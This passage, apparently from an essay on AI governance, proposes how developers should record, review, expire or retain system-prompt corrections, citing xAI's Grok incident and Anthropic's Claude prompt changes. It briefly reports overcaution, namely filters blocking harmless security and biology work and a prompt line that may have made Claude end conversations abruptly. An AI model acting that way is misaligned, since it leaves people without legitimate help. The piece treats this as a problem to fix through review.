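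After the episode, xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the threads that had provoked the worst answers, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. One useful check would compare the full text the model receives with a list of approved instructions every time the code changes. Publishing the prompt isn't enough. xAI had done that after an earlier incident in May, but readers probably couldn't have seen the old instructions, because separate code added them later.

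### What a review record should contain

Such a list is more useful if it also explains why each correction exists and when someone must reconsider it. For the image generator that draws only male surgeons, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | The head of image quality, with a named deputy |
| Reason | Without the correction, 6 of 500 surgeon portraits showed women |
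| Scope and location | Requests that leave the person's sex open; one line in the prompt rewriter |
| Next review | 1 March 2028 or before the next image model's release, whichever comes first |
| Evidence for renewal | Without the correction, fewer than 30% of fresh surgeon portraits show women, and the correction still passes its tests on historical requests |
| Default result | The next release leaves the correction out |

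Each correction should be assigned to a role, not just a person, because people leave. Its review should be tied to both a date and a model version, because a new model can make the correction unnecessary immediately, and users and social standards can change even if the model doesn't.

In the entry for evidence, the developer has to state what result would end the correction. Otherwise the developer repeats the mistake of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which regularly reviewed their admissions programmes without naming any finding that would lead them to stop.

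If no one records why a correction was removed, later readers can only guess. Between versions 5.0 and 5.1 of Fable, Anthropic deleted a passage telling Claude not to foster over-reliance or encourage people to keep talking to it. Breunig suggests that the passage may have made Claude end conversations too abruptly or reduced how much people used the product. These explanations call for very different reactions, but readers can't tell from the published text which is right.

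The record should also include retired corrections and their test requests, but not in code that could reactivate them. Anthropic dropped the instruction against "genuinely" and "honestly" with Opus 4.7, then added it back in Fable 5.1. A developer who kept the original tests can quickly check whether an old problem has returned.

Anthropic has adopted some of these practices for Claude Code. After the episode with the word limits, it promised to test every system prompt change broadly on each model and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also built tools for reviewing and auditing changes. It added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude, to restrict model-specific changes to the models they target. It did not mention expiry dates.

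### Expiry or renewal by default

The default matters most when nobody does the review, because it then determines whether the correction expires or stays in place.

Expiry removes corrections that nobody is willing to defend, as the first round of anti-dumping reviews did with old duties. It also counters owners' tendency to keep corrections when keeping them takes no effort. An owner who deletes a correction may get the blame if the problem returns, while few people will notice the benefit of a shorter prompt.

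But a missed renewal deadline isn't evidence that the problem has gone. The Texas medical board nearly expired because of an unrelated political dispute, and a correction could lapse because its owner was on holiday. A company with hundreds of corrections might also start renewing them without looking at the evidence.

The choice depends on how likely the correction is to be needed still, and on the harm from each mistake. If nobody has reviewed it, expiry is the better default when:

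q × L < (1 − q) × K

Here q is the probability that the correction is still needed, L is the harm from letting a needed correction lapse, and K is the harm from keeping an unneeded one. If q is 10%, letting the correction expire is better unless L is more than nine times K. L is probably not that large for an instruction about overused words, but for one about suicide it could easily be hundreds of times K.

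Most corrections to style, and many to images, should therefore expire by default. But removing a correction can have unexpected effects, so its expiry shouldn't automatically change the live product. The developer should first leave it out of the next test version and run the usual checks. If the problem returns, the owner has evidence for renewing the correction.

The switch to a new model is a natural time to test old corrections. The developer can start with a nearly empty prompt and add back only the corrections the new model needs. This applies Chief Justice Roberts's question about whether anyone would adopt the old rule today, and it avoids much of the trouble with overlapping instructions. This approach would be risky for corrections against rare or serious failures, because a few weeks of testing may not reveal those failures.

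The developer should extend the removal gradually to more users and keep monitoring its effects. Anthropic plans gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might make its models less capable. In spring 2026, it at first struggled to distinguish complaints about real faults from normal variation in user feedback, so a trial needs measurements planned in advance as well as a way for users to complain.

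### Corrections that should not lapse automatically

Corrections that guard against severe harm need regular review, but they should stay in force until someone with the authority to remove them decides to do so. They include safeguards against output that encourages suicide, sexually exploits children or helps with mass-casualty weapons. The same rule may suit a correction to a hiring model, because an applicant rejected because the correction lapsed may never find out why.

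Removing a correction is harder to test when the harm is rare. If a dangerous answer appears in 0.1% of relevant conversations, a removal test with a margin of 0.05 percentage points needs about 49,400 conversations with the correction and as many without it. Even that margin would allow the rate of dangerous answers to rise by almost half. The developer should also test requests designed to provoke the harm, since random requests may contain too few serious cases.

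For such harms, a correction can also be worth keeping when the model behaves well without it. Fable 5.1's prompt has a new line telling Claude not to say that self-harm works or helps, even if the user says so first. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains its models on such rules and that the line is an extra precaution. If so, removing the line in a test might not change the model's behavior, but the line could still help in an unusual conversation where the training fails. In a related point about Grok, Messing compared relying on a single system prompt to "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

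These safeguards are still worth reviewing because they can be too broad. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5's filters for cyberattacks and biology may also block harmless security work and useful research. A review could narrow such a filter without removing it.

Instructions about the lasting legal differences discussed earlier shouldn't expire on a set date either. A developer can't let a legally required safeguard lapse just because its review date has passed.

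Owners will be tempted to classify ordinary corrections as severe-harm safeguards to avoid having to renew them. Someone other than the owner should therefore approve each exemption, using a written list of the harms that qualify.
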